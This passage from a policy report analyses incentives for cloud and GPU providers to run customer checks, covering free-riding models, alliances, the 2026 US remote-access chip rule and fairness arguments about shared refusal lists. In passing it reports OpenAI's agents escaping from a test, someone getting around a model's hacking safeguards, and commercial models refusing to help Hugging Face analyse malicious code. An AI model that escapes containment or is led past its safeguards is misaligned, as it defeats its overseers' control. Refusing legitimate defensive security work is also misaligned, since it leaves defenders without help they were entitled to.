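In every row, adoption stops when adopters' firewalls block a quarter of all attacks at the source. The better the outgoing protection, the fewer adopters it takes to reach that point. Khouzani and colleagues point out that firewall makers therefore sell more by omitting outgoing protection. If every provider had to run the 80% version, each would suffer only 4 attacks, and its total cost, counted in attacks, would be 64 instead of 75. To get this result, a regulator would have to set rules for both the firewalls and the providers.

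Their model has no tipping point, because each adoption makes the next one less attractive. But it excludes firewalls that cooperate to improve detection. Providers that share warnings about refused customers cooperate in a similar way, and a check that works better as more companies join could have a tipping point.

### Checks that protect only strangers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check that screens out an extortion gang is an extreme case of an outgoing check. Refusing the gang doesn't change the cloud company's own p and q, so in Kunreuther and Heal's terms the check is worth nothing to the company however many rivals adopt it, and there is no tipping point. The company also loses the gang's rent, $28,800 a month for sixteen H100s, to any rival that accepts the gang.

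All these models count only losses to the companies making the decision. They leave out losses to outsiders such as the hospital, so even the level of adoption that would be best for the companies as a group may be too low for the public. Providers have the least reason to buy the checks that most help outsiders.

Some of what looks like free-riding is probably due to inexperience or a shortage of staff. Security fixes protect a provider's own business, so even a selfish provider should install them promptly. Yet most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested were slow to do so.

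Companies can also free-ride on their suppliers and customers. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a model by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and the article's author, in which one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another builds a product on it. If a rule sets a weak safety standard for the product company alone, the developer may cut its spending on safety by more than the product company adds, making the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable requirements on both companies avoided this problem in the model and sometimes left both better off. A cloud company might similarly leave checking to the developer that rents its machines, while the developer assumes that the cloud company is doing it.

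### Why providers may do more than the models predict

The best reason to expect less free-riding is that many checks also save the provider money. A customer who pays with a stolen card may attack a hospital, and he will also leave the provider with an unpaid bill. Voci says the Chamber's members invest substantial resources in deterring abuse. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with providers' privacy policies, which allow them to exchange fraud records. This financial motive is weakest when a criminal gang pays its bills on time.

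The models also leave out companies that are much larger than the rest. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) assumes so many participants that one company's choice hardly affects the others, and the companies in Kunreuther and Heal's model are identical. But AWS has 26% of cloud revenue. Suppose a check costs $1 and prevents $5 of harm, spread among cloud users in proportion to each provider's market share. If providers bore all their own customers' losses, AWS would recover $1.30 and profit from the check. Azure, with 19% of the market, would recover 95 cents, and a neocloud with 0.04% would recover a fifth of a cent. Providers don't bear all of their customers' losses, so these figures are upper limits, but they suggest that the companies with the most capacity also have the most reason to adopt.

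Displacement can push providers to adopt incoming checks. If an intruder picks one of 20 clouds at random, each has a 5% chance of being the target. Once ten of them have visibly better security, he chooses among the other ten, and their risk doubles to 10%. Each adoption therefore gives the remaining providers more reason to adopt, which is the reverse of free-riding. Outgoing checks instead displace paying customers, whom other providers may be glad to take.

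Reputation motivates providers most when customers can see that they are at risk themselves, as when SemiAnalysis told neoclouds' customers and investors about unfixed flaws. CoreWeave's framework is also a way of competing on security. But a customer who checks whether a cloud keeps its data private has little reason to ask whether that cloud rents machines to extortionists.

Liability could make providers pay for harm to outsiders, but when Kunreuther and Heal wrote, they knew of no case in which a court had held a company liable for another's losses because it had failed to invest in protection. They thought one reason was the difficulty of proving where the damage began. Insurance has a similar gap, since each insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. A single insurer covering every company would have a reason to reward precautions that protect the others.

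A government order can suddenly make it costly for a provider to lack a check. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A provider that expects such an order might build an identity system in advance, even if the system would rarely pay for itself otherwise.

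Finally, the models treat adoption as a single decision, whereas large providers deal with each other for years. In the two-provider example with a check costing 30, suppose both have adopted it and A considers stopping. A's cost would fall from 30 to 20 in the first year. If B found out and stopped too, each would lose 44 a year from then on, 14 more than before. A would then do better to keep the check unless it values next year's money at less than about 42% of this year's.

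That threat works only if B notices. A provider can open an account with a rival to see whether it asks for a passport, but it can't easily tell whether the rival still monitors outgoing traffic. Three hyperscalers could monitor each other's sign-up pages, but they are unlikely to do the same for the 300-plus smaller companies. If one of those companies dropped its checks, hyperscalers that dropped their own in response would hurt themselves far more than the offender.

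## How buyers, alliances and governments bring in the remaining providers

Hyperscalers can do little to punish a small rival that drops its safety checks. But the rival still needs customers, chips and a legal right to operate, so a large customer, a chip supplier or a government can require the checks in return. AI companies also formed several voluntary alliances in 2026, which rely on persuasion.

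### Ratings and contract terms

A customer who can't test a cloud company's security can use somebody else's rating. A bank that rented GPUs only from providers that won a SemiAnalysis medal in September 2026 could choose from 19 of the 323 companies listed. The others would lose the bank's business but could still serve everyone else.

That loss can change a provider's decision. In the earlier example with two cloud providers, a check that cost 30 saved a provider only 14 if the other lacked it, so neither adopted it. If a customer offered a contract worth more than 16 in profit, but only to providers with the check, each would adopt it whatever the other did.

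This pressure works best on companies that want large corporate customers. These companies hold most of the rented GPUs, so ratings could bring most of the market's capacity under a check. A company that earns its money from people renting a few GPUs with a payment card has little reason to care about its rating, and an extortion gang needs only one such company to rent from.

Ratings also cover only what the rater measures. SemiAnalysis's security tests looked mainly at whether one customer could reach another's data, so a cloud company could do well on them and still rent machines to anybody.

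Large AI developers have more power over providers than most customers do, because one contract can fill a data centre. A developer could require a neocloud to install security fixes within a week, accept inspections and report break-ins, and could take its business elsewhere if the neocloud refused. Few of these contracts are public, so it is unclear how many include such terms. A developer is likely to ask for isolation, because it wants to keep intruders away from its models, but it has much less reason to care whether the neocloud checks the identity of a customer renting sixteen GPUs.

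Contracts can cover a customer's customers too. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, advises data-centre owners to prohibit resale to companies from certain countries, and to reserve the right to audit customers, suspend them or end the contract. This advice concerns export controls, but the same clauses could require a reseller to verify its own customers.

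### How large mail companies changed email

In email, a few large companies have changed the behaviour of a whole industry. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to set up authentication, which lets Gmail check that a message comes from the domain it names. Senders who refuse can still send email, but they can't count on it reaching Gmail users.

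CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* argues that governments could buy AI services only from companies that follow a common standard for identifying, monitoring and filtering what their models produce, and could require the same standard for services that children can use. The author, Justin Flores, has written a proposed standard of this kind, so he has an interest in the idea. The proposal resembles the new US policy on synthetic DNA, under which federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers.

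The email rule works because senders can reach Gmail users only through Gmail. A gang that rents machines from a careless neocloud can attack a hospital without going through AWS or any government department, so their refusal to buy from the neocloud doesn't stop the attack. The closest equivalents to Gmail are companies the neocloud can't do without, such as the network carriers that cut off McColo or the payment companies that pressured Civitai. Authentication also shows only where a message came from, and a spammer can authenticate his own domain.

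### Nvidia's conditions for selling chips

Most neoclouds depend on Nvidia's chips, which gives Nvidia more power over them than any one customer has. In November 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia's staff apparently gave the instruction verbally, for new contracts anywhere in the world. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* dates the instruction to the summer. The FT had five sources, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

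A limit on the Chinese share of a cloud company's business doesn't necessarily reduce how much computing power Chinese companies get. Suppose a cloud company rents 60 of its 100 servers to Chinese customers. If it adds 25 servers for other customers, the Chinese share falls to 48%, which meets a 50% limit, and the Chinese customers keep all 60 servers. But the company has to find those other customers, which a Singapore-based provider said was hard outside the United States, according to World Journal's *Nvidia突祭限制令 要求資料中心客戶的中國業務「不得過半」*, a Chinese-language account of the Financial Times report.

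Earlier in the year, Nvidia had drawn up a list of buyers that had passed stricter checks, which cut the number of Asian companies able to buy its AI chips by more than half. World Journal reports that fewer smuggled chips then reached China, and that this pushed more Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Nvidia also requires companies to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to remain official partners.

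The conditions became harsher after the US government announced its own restrictions on 16 November. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds to stop serving Chinese firms if they wanted more chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes this to two people and says the ban applies if any part of a neocloud's capacity goes to Chinese companies.

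A neocloud that refuses these conditions keeps the chips it has but may be unable to buy more. This is a serious threat to a company that wants to grow, even in countries where no law requires a check. However, the reported conditions concern only where customers come from. A neocloud has to find out who owns its customers to comply. It could use the same records to recognise a fraudster, but the conditions don't require this.

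### Three voluntary alliances

AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the August 2026 open letter on cyber defence. The full text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and to demand better security in what it buys. It also calls on security and technology companies to share threat information, and on AI developers to provide money, training and access to their models, especially for hospitals and water utilities. Customer verification by cloud companies is not among its recommendations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the signatories made no specific commitments and set no deadlines.

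Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to produce shared security tools. Its stated scope includes identity, isolation, logs and model scanning, all relevant to providers' checks. Members include Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. But the launch materials contained no charter, governing board or schedule, according to The Hacker News. The first new contribution was NOOA, Nvidia's framework for building AI agents whose actions are easier to test and trace. NOOA does not confine agents that misbehave, so users have to run it inside a separate barrier such as a virtual machine.

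Nvidia used the break-in at Hugging Face to argue for such an alliance. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they rejected the malicious code it needed them to examine. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Such free tools could make checks cheaper for small providers, including ones that never join the alliance, but they don't give a provider a reason to check for harm to strangers.

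The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more definite commitments. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with President Trump on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy advanced models agreed to four layers of control:

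- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for this work. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

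Controls on a developer's own tests could protect many outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test. But the Accord does not require Google or SpaceX to check the people who rent their machines.

Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds take about 45% of the market's revenue, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the AI accord. AMD's chief executive also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft.

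| Alliance | Cloud providers and model hosts known to have joined | Known to have stayed out | What members have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on cyber defence, August 2026 | AWS, Microsoft | None identified | Nothing; the letter contains recommendations |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, July 2026 | Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, SpaceX's AI division | Google, Anthropic | No published duties |
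| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, SpaceX, Anthropic | Amazon, Microsoft | Voluntary duties for their own AI models, with dates in December and January |

The table leaves AWS out of the Open Secure AI Alliance row because The Hacker News, which names only some of the 37 members, does not mention AWS. The Hacker News also names no neocloud that mainly rents out GPUs.

A company faces no formal penalty for refusing to join any of these alliances, and apparently none for signing the Accord and missing a deadline. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving his new AI task force a role in enforcing them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach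 as self-policing.

Public promises can still have some effect. An auditor may find a problem that a company would rather have ignored. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which a government or a large customer could later make compulsory. These effects are most likely among companies with a reputation to protect, while the most careless neoclouds have little reason to join.

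### The unfinished US proposal on foreign customers

The 2024 US proposal would have reached every US cloud company and its resellers, including those under no pressure from large customers or alliances. Allison and Triolo trace it to an order that Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. Industry opposition stalled the first attempt to write the rules, but the Biden administration revived the plan with a new emphasis on AI.

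Cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned the accounts. If a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model, the company would also have had to report the expected computing power, the dates, details of the model and the customer's security practices. The government could have used "special measures" to make the company close a dangerous customer's account or refuse to open one.

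The identity check would have applied to a foreign gang renting sixteen GPUs, which a threshold for large training runs would not. The check would not have applied to an American gang, or to a foreign gang that rented from a foreign company.

The Department of Commerce planned to finish the rules by the end of 2024 but did not appear to have done so by December 2026. Trump had meanwhile revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training, though the identity checks rested on his own 2021 order. The costs and duties in the proposal are therefore still plans, and US cloud companies have no general legal duty to verify every foreign customer.

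Foreign governments might also have resisted. Allison and Triolo expected allies to be wary of the US government's power to cut their companies off from the cloud. They suggested an international system in which AI developers would report to their own governments, and those governments would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had filed its report. Such a system could cover more providers than a US rule, but it would take years of diplomacy.

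### How the November 2026 rule counts chips

The United States did finish a rule about one kind of foreign customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 in response to Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they could not buy. The rule took effect three days later, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

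Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. These are companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

TPP stands for total processing performance. It measures how fast a chip calculates, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

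TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the limit by that figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, according to estimates in National Law Review (2026):

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
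|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The roughly 36,000 B200s that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia would be about 108 times the limit. The extortion gang's sixteen H100s would be about 2% of it, even if the gang were based in a restricted country. The limit is low compared with the largest training runs. On 758 H100s, the earlier example's training run of 10^26 calculations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore applies to companies that rent chips to run finished models or train smaller ones.

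BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers". *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes these as separate sites that networks connect into one pool of computing power. Three sites with 400 H100s each would have about 6.3 million TPP apiece, which is below the limit. If a Chinese company used all three as one system, the total would be 19 million and the supplier would need a licence.

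This makes the rule harder to avoid by splitting work across providers, as a customer could do when each provider applies its KYC threshold separately. It may not help when the providers are unconnected. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten cloud providers for separate jobs and stay below the limit at each one. If it connected the chips for one training run, they might count as linked, but each provider might not know about the other nine.

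### Asking about customers' customers

Suppose a server maker wants to sell B200s to a cloud company in Japan. The server maker must first find out how the cloud company checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The cloud company says it plans to rent 400 of the chips to a firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent. Those chips add up to 14.4 million TPP, so the server maker needs a licence.

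The answer could be the same if the renter were a Japanese start-up with no Chinese owners. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts access for a customer that trains or provides AI models for a company from a restricted country. The cloud company therefore has to ask what its customers do for their own customers.

If the cloud company can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the server maker knows about a forbidden use. As Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, "knowledge" in these regulations already includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. Before shipping, the server maker must resolve the doubt with other evidence, get a licence or give up the sale.

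The presumption reverses the usual incentive not to look into customers, because a cloud company's ignorance can now stop it from buying chips.

The buyer's duties continue after the sale. If the Japanese company has no restricted customers when it buys the chips but later rents more than the limit to one, it needs permission for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed, so a data centre that was over the limit when the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Operators can be liable even if somebody else imported the chips, and foreign data centres run by US companies have no general exemption.

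BIS also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for approved companies.

Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it more authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but the Senate has not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*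 (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

BIS also said that a 2023 rule had always covered data centres where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. Companies that relied on the earlier advice may now have to decide whether to report themselves.

### What the rule does not cover

The rule limits who gets large amounts of computing power, and only indirectly what they do with it. It doesn't require a cloud company to install security fixes, keep customers' systems separate or stop its machines from attacking others. A company from a country outside the restricted group can rent 10,000 chips for fraud without exceeding the limit, unless it is working for somebody who counts towards the limit. Purpose matters mainly for one exception. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as choosing which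 products to show a shopper, doesn't need a licence if the supplier reports it, although Katten notes that another part of BIS's text seems to contradict this.

The rule also does not cover chips in US data centres, because they are not exports. National Law Review points out that a Chinese company could rent chips in the United States without triggering the rule. Nor does it cover harm that Americans do to each other using machines in the United States. The finished 2026 rule therefore covers a narrower range of misuse than the unfinished 2024 proposal, but it has a much wider effect on foreign cloud companies.

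Other governments have laws that overlap with some of the checks. The European Union's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, and the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations place similar duties on cloud companies. Both generally exempt the smallest companies, and neither requires providers to verify everyone who rents a GPU. The EU's AI Act places its duties for powerful general-purpose models on their developers, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires model hosts to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports.

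China's Cybersecurity Law is closer to KYC than the European laws are, though it was not written for GPU rental. It requires companies that provide internet access, domain registration, publishing or messaging services to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who withholds them. None of these laws requires chip sellers to ask who will rent the chips, as the US rule does.

### Moving to providers outside the rule's reach

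The US rule partly addresses the risk that customers will leave for providers that don't have to follow strict rules, because it applies to the chips whatever the cloud company's nationality. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot was apparently trying to rent chips in Europe. A Chinese company would not escape the rule by moving from Malaysia to Europe, because the limit applies to data centres worldwide. BIS also claims authority over certain advanced chips made outside the United States, even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign server.

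Chip sellers' behaviour gives some early support to this argument. Within days of the rule's release, they were reportedly refusing to supply neoclouds that rented even a small part of their capacity to Chinese firms, although the rule allows access up to the limit. A seller with plenty of other buyers may find it easier to refuse these customers entirely than to check how many chips each one uses. CNBC's sources said that sellers also seemed to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have served Chinese companies. These reports show that the rule affected sales, but not how much total computing power Chinese companies lost.

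Prices suggest that the chips were already hard to replace. The Financial Times reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market but sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Buyers with equally good alternatives would probably not pay almost five times as much. But the price gap also leaves smugglers up to $2.2 million per rack for costs and profit. Earlier that year, prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA. The article also mentions a report linking 32 restricted B300s to China Telecom.

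China is also reducing its dependence on chips that Washington can control. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new guidance would require state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres less than 30% complete would have to remove foreign chips they had already installed, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly set to ban foreign-made AI chips from state-funded data centers*. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough, the Chinese cloud companies expanding in Southeast Asia could rent them to customers anywhere without needing Nvidia.

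For now, control of chip supply is probably a good answer to the objection for customers who need tens of thousands of the best chips, but a poor one for a gang that needs sixteen. A government could allow chip sales only to cloud companies that run KYC on every customer, but a small company could buy used chips or rent from a reseller, and it might already own all the chips it needs. In that case, refusing to sell it more would have little effect until its chips became too old to rent out.

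## Protection that people cannot refuse

When a cloud company turns away an extortion gang, a hospital that the gang would have attacked becomes safer and can't decline that benefit. The company's honest customers take on a burden, because they have to show their passports, and they can avoid this only by renting from someone else. People might use "can't opt out" to describe both the hospital's benefit and the customers' burden.

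### People who never asked for protection

Suppose a security company offers free monitoring to 1,000 clinics and 300 sign up. The other 700 get nothing, and they may include the clinics with no technical staff. If a cloud company's identity check makes a gang give up attacking clinics, all 1,000 are safer, including those that have never heard of the check. This matters even more for people who have no reason to sign up because they don't know they are at risk, such as a student whose classmate is planning to make fake nudes of her.

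The check protects all these people only if the cloud company's customers can't opt out of it. If even a few customers could decline an identity check, the people planning to misuse the machines would probably be among them.

The cloud company can't charge the clinics for this protection, because it can't withhold it from one that doesn't pay. A company that rents servers can object or switch providers if its provider weakens its security. A clinic has no contract with the provider and would probably never learn that the provider had dropped its identity checks. The provider therefore hears from customers annoyed by the checks but rarely from the people the checks protect.

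People who feel safer may also relax their own precautions. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would do $5 million of damage. Good backups cost $300,000 a year and would reduce the damage by 80%, saving $400,000 a year on average, so the hospital buys them. If cloud companies' checks then cut the chance of an attack to 6%, the backups save only $240,000 a year, and a hospital that considers only its budget drops them.

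| | Expected damage a year | Cost of backups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, hospital has backups | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Checks, hospital keeps backups | $60,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Checks, hospital drops backups | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

The hospital saves $100,000 a year, but the expected damage triples. Patients whose operations the hospital postpones could be worse off than if no cloud company had run a check. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. It may be uncommon, since a hospital that doesn't know about the checks will relax only if it notices that attacks have become rarer.

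### Whether free-riders owe anything

A cloud company can't charge its rivals for the protection they get from its checks, but they might still have a moral duty to contribute. Philosophers have argued over a similar duty to explain why people should obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) credits the classic statement to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1955. John Rawls later called it the "duty of fair play". Applied to cloud companies, the argument goes like this:

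1. Some providers run a joint scheme with common rules, and following the rules costs them money or customers.
2. The scheme is reasonably just and benefits everyone who takes part.
3. A provider outside the scheme also benefits from the restraint of those inside it.
4. Anyone who benefits from other people's restraint in such a scheme owes them similar restraint.
5. The outside provider therefore owes it to the others to run the check too.

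On this view, free-riding is wrong even if the scheme would survive it, so a neocloud can't excuse itself by saying it is too small to matter.

Cloud companies probably do not have a joint scheme. Most adopted their checks separately and under their own rules, unlike the DNA companies that agreed on a common screening method. There may also be little benefit to repay. Simmons writes in *Justification and Legitimacy* that Rawls's version concerns advantages that people can get only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. Protection against misuse that needs only a few GPUs fits this description, because a gang needs just one careless provider. As long as the gang can easily find one, the other providers' checks give people little protection.

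Robert Nozick objected to the whole idea of owing people for benefits one did not request. He imagined neighbours who start a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. You have sometimes enjoyed the programmes, but you never agreed to take part. When your day comes, must you take your turn? Nozick's answer was "surely not". His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. A group starts a scheme without your agreement, and you benefit from it anyway.
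2. You might enjoy the benefits and still prefer to go without them than to pay your share.
3. People can't put you in their debt just by giving you something you didn't ask for.
4. You therefore owe them nothing, even though you benefited.

Nozick also considered a weaker principle, under which people owe a share only if they gain more from the scheme than they give up. He still objected, because the person who gains least might owe as much as the person who gains most, and because people who prefer a different scheme would be helping to entrench this one. A small neocloud could raise both objections to identity checks. It pays more per account than a large company does, and it might think the money would do more good spent on isolating customers from each other.

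George Klosko, who defends the fairness argument, replies that Nozick's example works because the entertainment is trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can owe a share without having agreed if the benefits are worth the effort, nearly everyone needs them, and the scheme divides benefits and burdens fairly.

The earlier example of two cloud providers that can infect each other seems to meet these conditions when the check costs 30. If only one provider adopts it, the adopter bears a cost of 60 and the free-rider 20. Klosko's conditions suggest that the free-rider should pay for the check, because both providers would be 14 better off than with no checks. Nozick would say the free-rider owes nothing unless it agreed.

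A. John Simmons takes a position between them. He thinks that merely receiving a benefit creates no obligation, but that accepting one can, if people know it comes from others' cooperation and consider it worth what they must do in return. A neocloud that asks other companies for their warnings and uses them has accepted a benefit, so it has a weaker excuse for never sending any than one that merely suffers fewer break-ins.

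The hospital probably owes the cloud companies nothing in particular under any of these views. It doesn't rent out machines, so it has no customers to check. At most, it could contribute money, perhaps through taxes, or improve its own security.

Fairness to other providers is also a weak reason to adopt checks that protect only strangers. If a hyperscaler keeps a gang from attacking hospitals, a rival cloud company doesn't benefit and so owes the hyperscaler nothing. A better reason is that a company that rents machines to the gang without asking questions helps it harm hospitals. Nozick's objection doesn't excuse that company, because the objection concerns debts for benefits, not responsibility for harm.

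### Customers who can't decline a check

As more providers adopt a check, it protects outsiders better, but customers who dislike it have fewer other providers to switch to. If every provider required a passport, anyone unwilling to show one would have to buy their own machines.

Customers lose some privacy. Allison and Triolo explain that under the 2024 US proposal, foreign customers training large models would have had to disclose whether they had suffered security breaches. Monitoring a training run may reveal a company's plans, but Ansari notes that monitoring what people ask a model affects users' privacy more directly. Their questions may reveal an illness or a failing marriage.

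Some rules exclude people because of their nationality. According to DIGIT, a US order was aimed only at foreign nationals, but it made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from everyone in June 2026. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the order followed reports that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking.

More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of them worked for companies that wanted to use the models, but their objection has merit because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone plans an attack. The ban excluded a security team at a Brazilian hospital as well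 as any foreign criminals, and it would have left American criminals with access if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones.

Customers may also not know why a provider has cut them off. Allison and Triolo gave this as one reason for allies to distrust the US power to close accounts. The French AI experts they cite also feared that the American plans would slow AI development in other countries and strengthen US dominance.

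### A hundred wrong flags for each right one

Even an accurate check can flag far more honest customers than abusive ones, because abuse is rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, one in 10,000 of them abusive, and its monitoring flags 99% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 99 abusive accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
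| Abusive | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 accounts the company flags, 99 are abusive, or just under 1%. If the company closed every flagged account, it would stop nearly all the abuse but shut out almost 10,000 honest customers.

A flag could instead lead to a closer review. If this second review is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 98 abusive accounts and 100 honest ones would fail both. At two hours per account and $118 an hour, reviewing every flagged account would cost about $2.4 million, or $2.38 for each of the million accounts. That is much less than the $39 of staff time that the US government estimated for an identity check.

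The share of flags that are mistaken also depends on who a provider's customers are. If one account in 100 is abusive, the same monitoring flags only one honest account for each abusive one. A careless provider that attracts customers refused elsewhere could therefore make proportionally fewer mistakes than a hyperscaler when acting on its flags, though it may be less inclined to act.

These error rates are invented, and providers do not appear to publish how often they wrongly refuse or cut off customers. Appeals would help to correct mistakes and show how common they are. A customer may have evidence that the provider lacks, such as a contract showing that a hospital hired him to test its defences. To use that evidence, he needs to know roughly what the provider suspects. But a detailed explanation would help a gang avoid detection next time, so the provider might ask for proof of authorisation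 without revealing which pattern caused the flag.

A company whose machines go offline may lose customers within days, before its appeal is decided. Until then, the provider could block only the suspicious connections, unless the account is attacking someone and a partial block won't stop the attack.

Nozick's views on risk support compensation as a further remedy. He thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those they put at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic whom they forbid to drive. He didn't think they owed anything to someone who lost his most profitable option but had other good ones. By that standard, an honest customer who can rent similar machines elsewhere may have little claim, but one whom every provider refuses has a much stronger claim.

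### One mistake on a shared list

If providers share a list of the people they have refused, one company's mistake can shut an honest customer out of every provider that uses the list.

Suppose every company runs identity checks that detect a bad customer 90% of the time and wrongly refuse an honest one 1% of the time. Each customer applies to up to ten companies until one accepts him, and the companies' mistakes are unrelated. The result depends on how many refusals it takes to put someone on the list:

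| Rule | Honest customer shut out everywhere | Bad customer gets in |
|---|---|---|
| No shared list | Almost never | 65% |
| Listed after one refusal | 1% | 10% |
| Listed after refusals by two companies | 0.01% | 19% |

Among 10,000 honest applicants, the one-refusal rule shuts out about 100 people and the two-refusal rule about one. Requiring a second refusal nearly doubles a bad customer's chance of getting in, but it is still far below the 65% chance without a list. Waiting for a second company to refuse someone therefore looks like a good compromise, at least for people who haven't yet attacked anyone.

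This works only if the companies decide separately. If they all check passports with the same software, and it can't read one country's documents, a second refusal adds no information. The software would shut out people from that country even without a shared list. The second company also shouldn't see the first one's refusal before deciding, because it might copy that decision.

Other limits could reduce the harm from mistakes. Providers could list only confirmed abuse, delete entries after a fixed period and send corrections to every company that received the original entry. They could also share the evidence behind a refusal, such as a stolen card number, and let each company judge it. These limits would slow action against a fast-moving gang. A provider could still send an urgent warning about an attack in progress and decide later whether the customer belongs on a long-term list.

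### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

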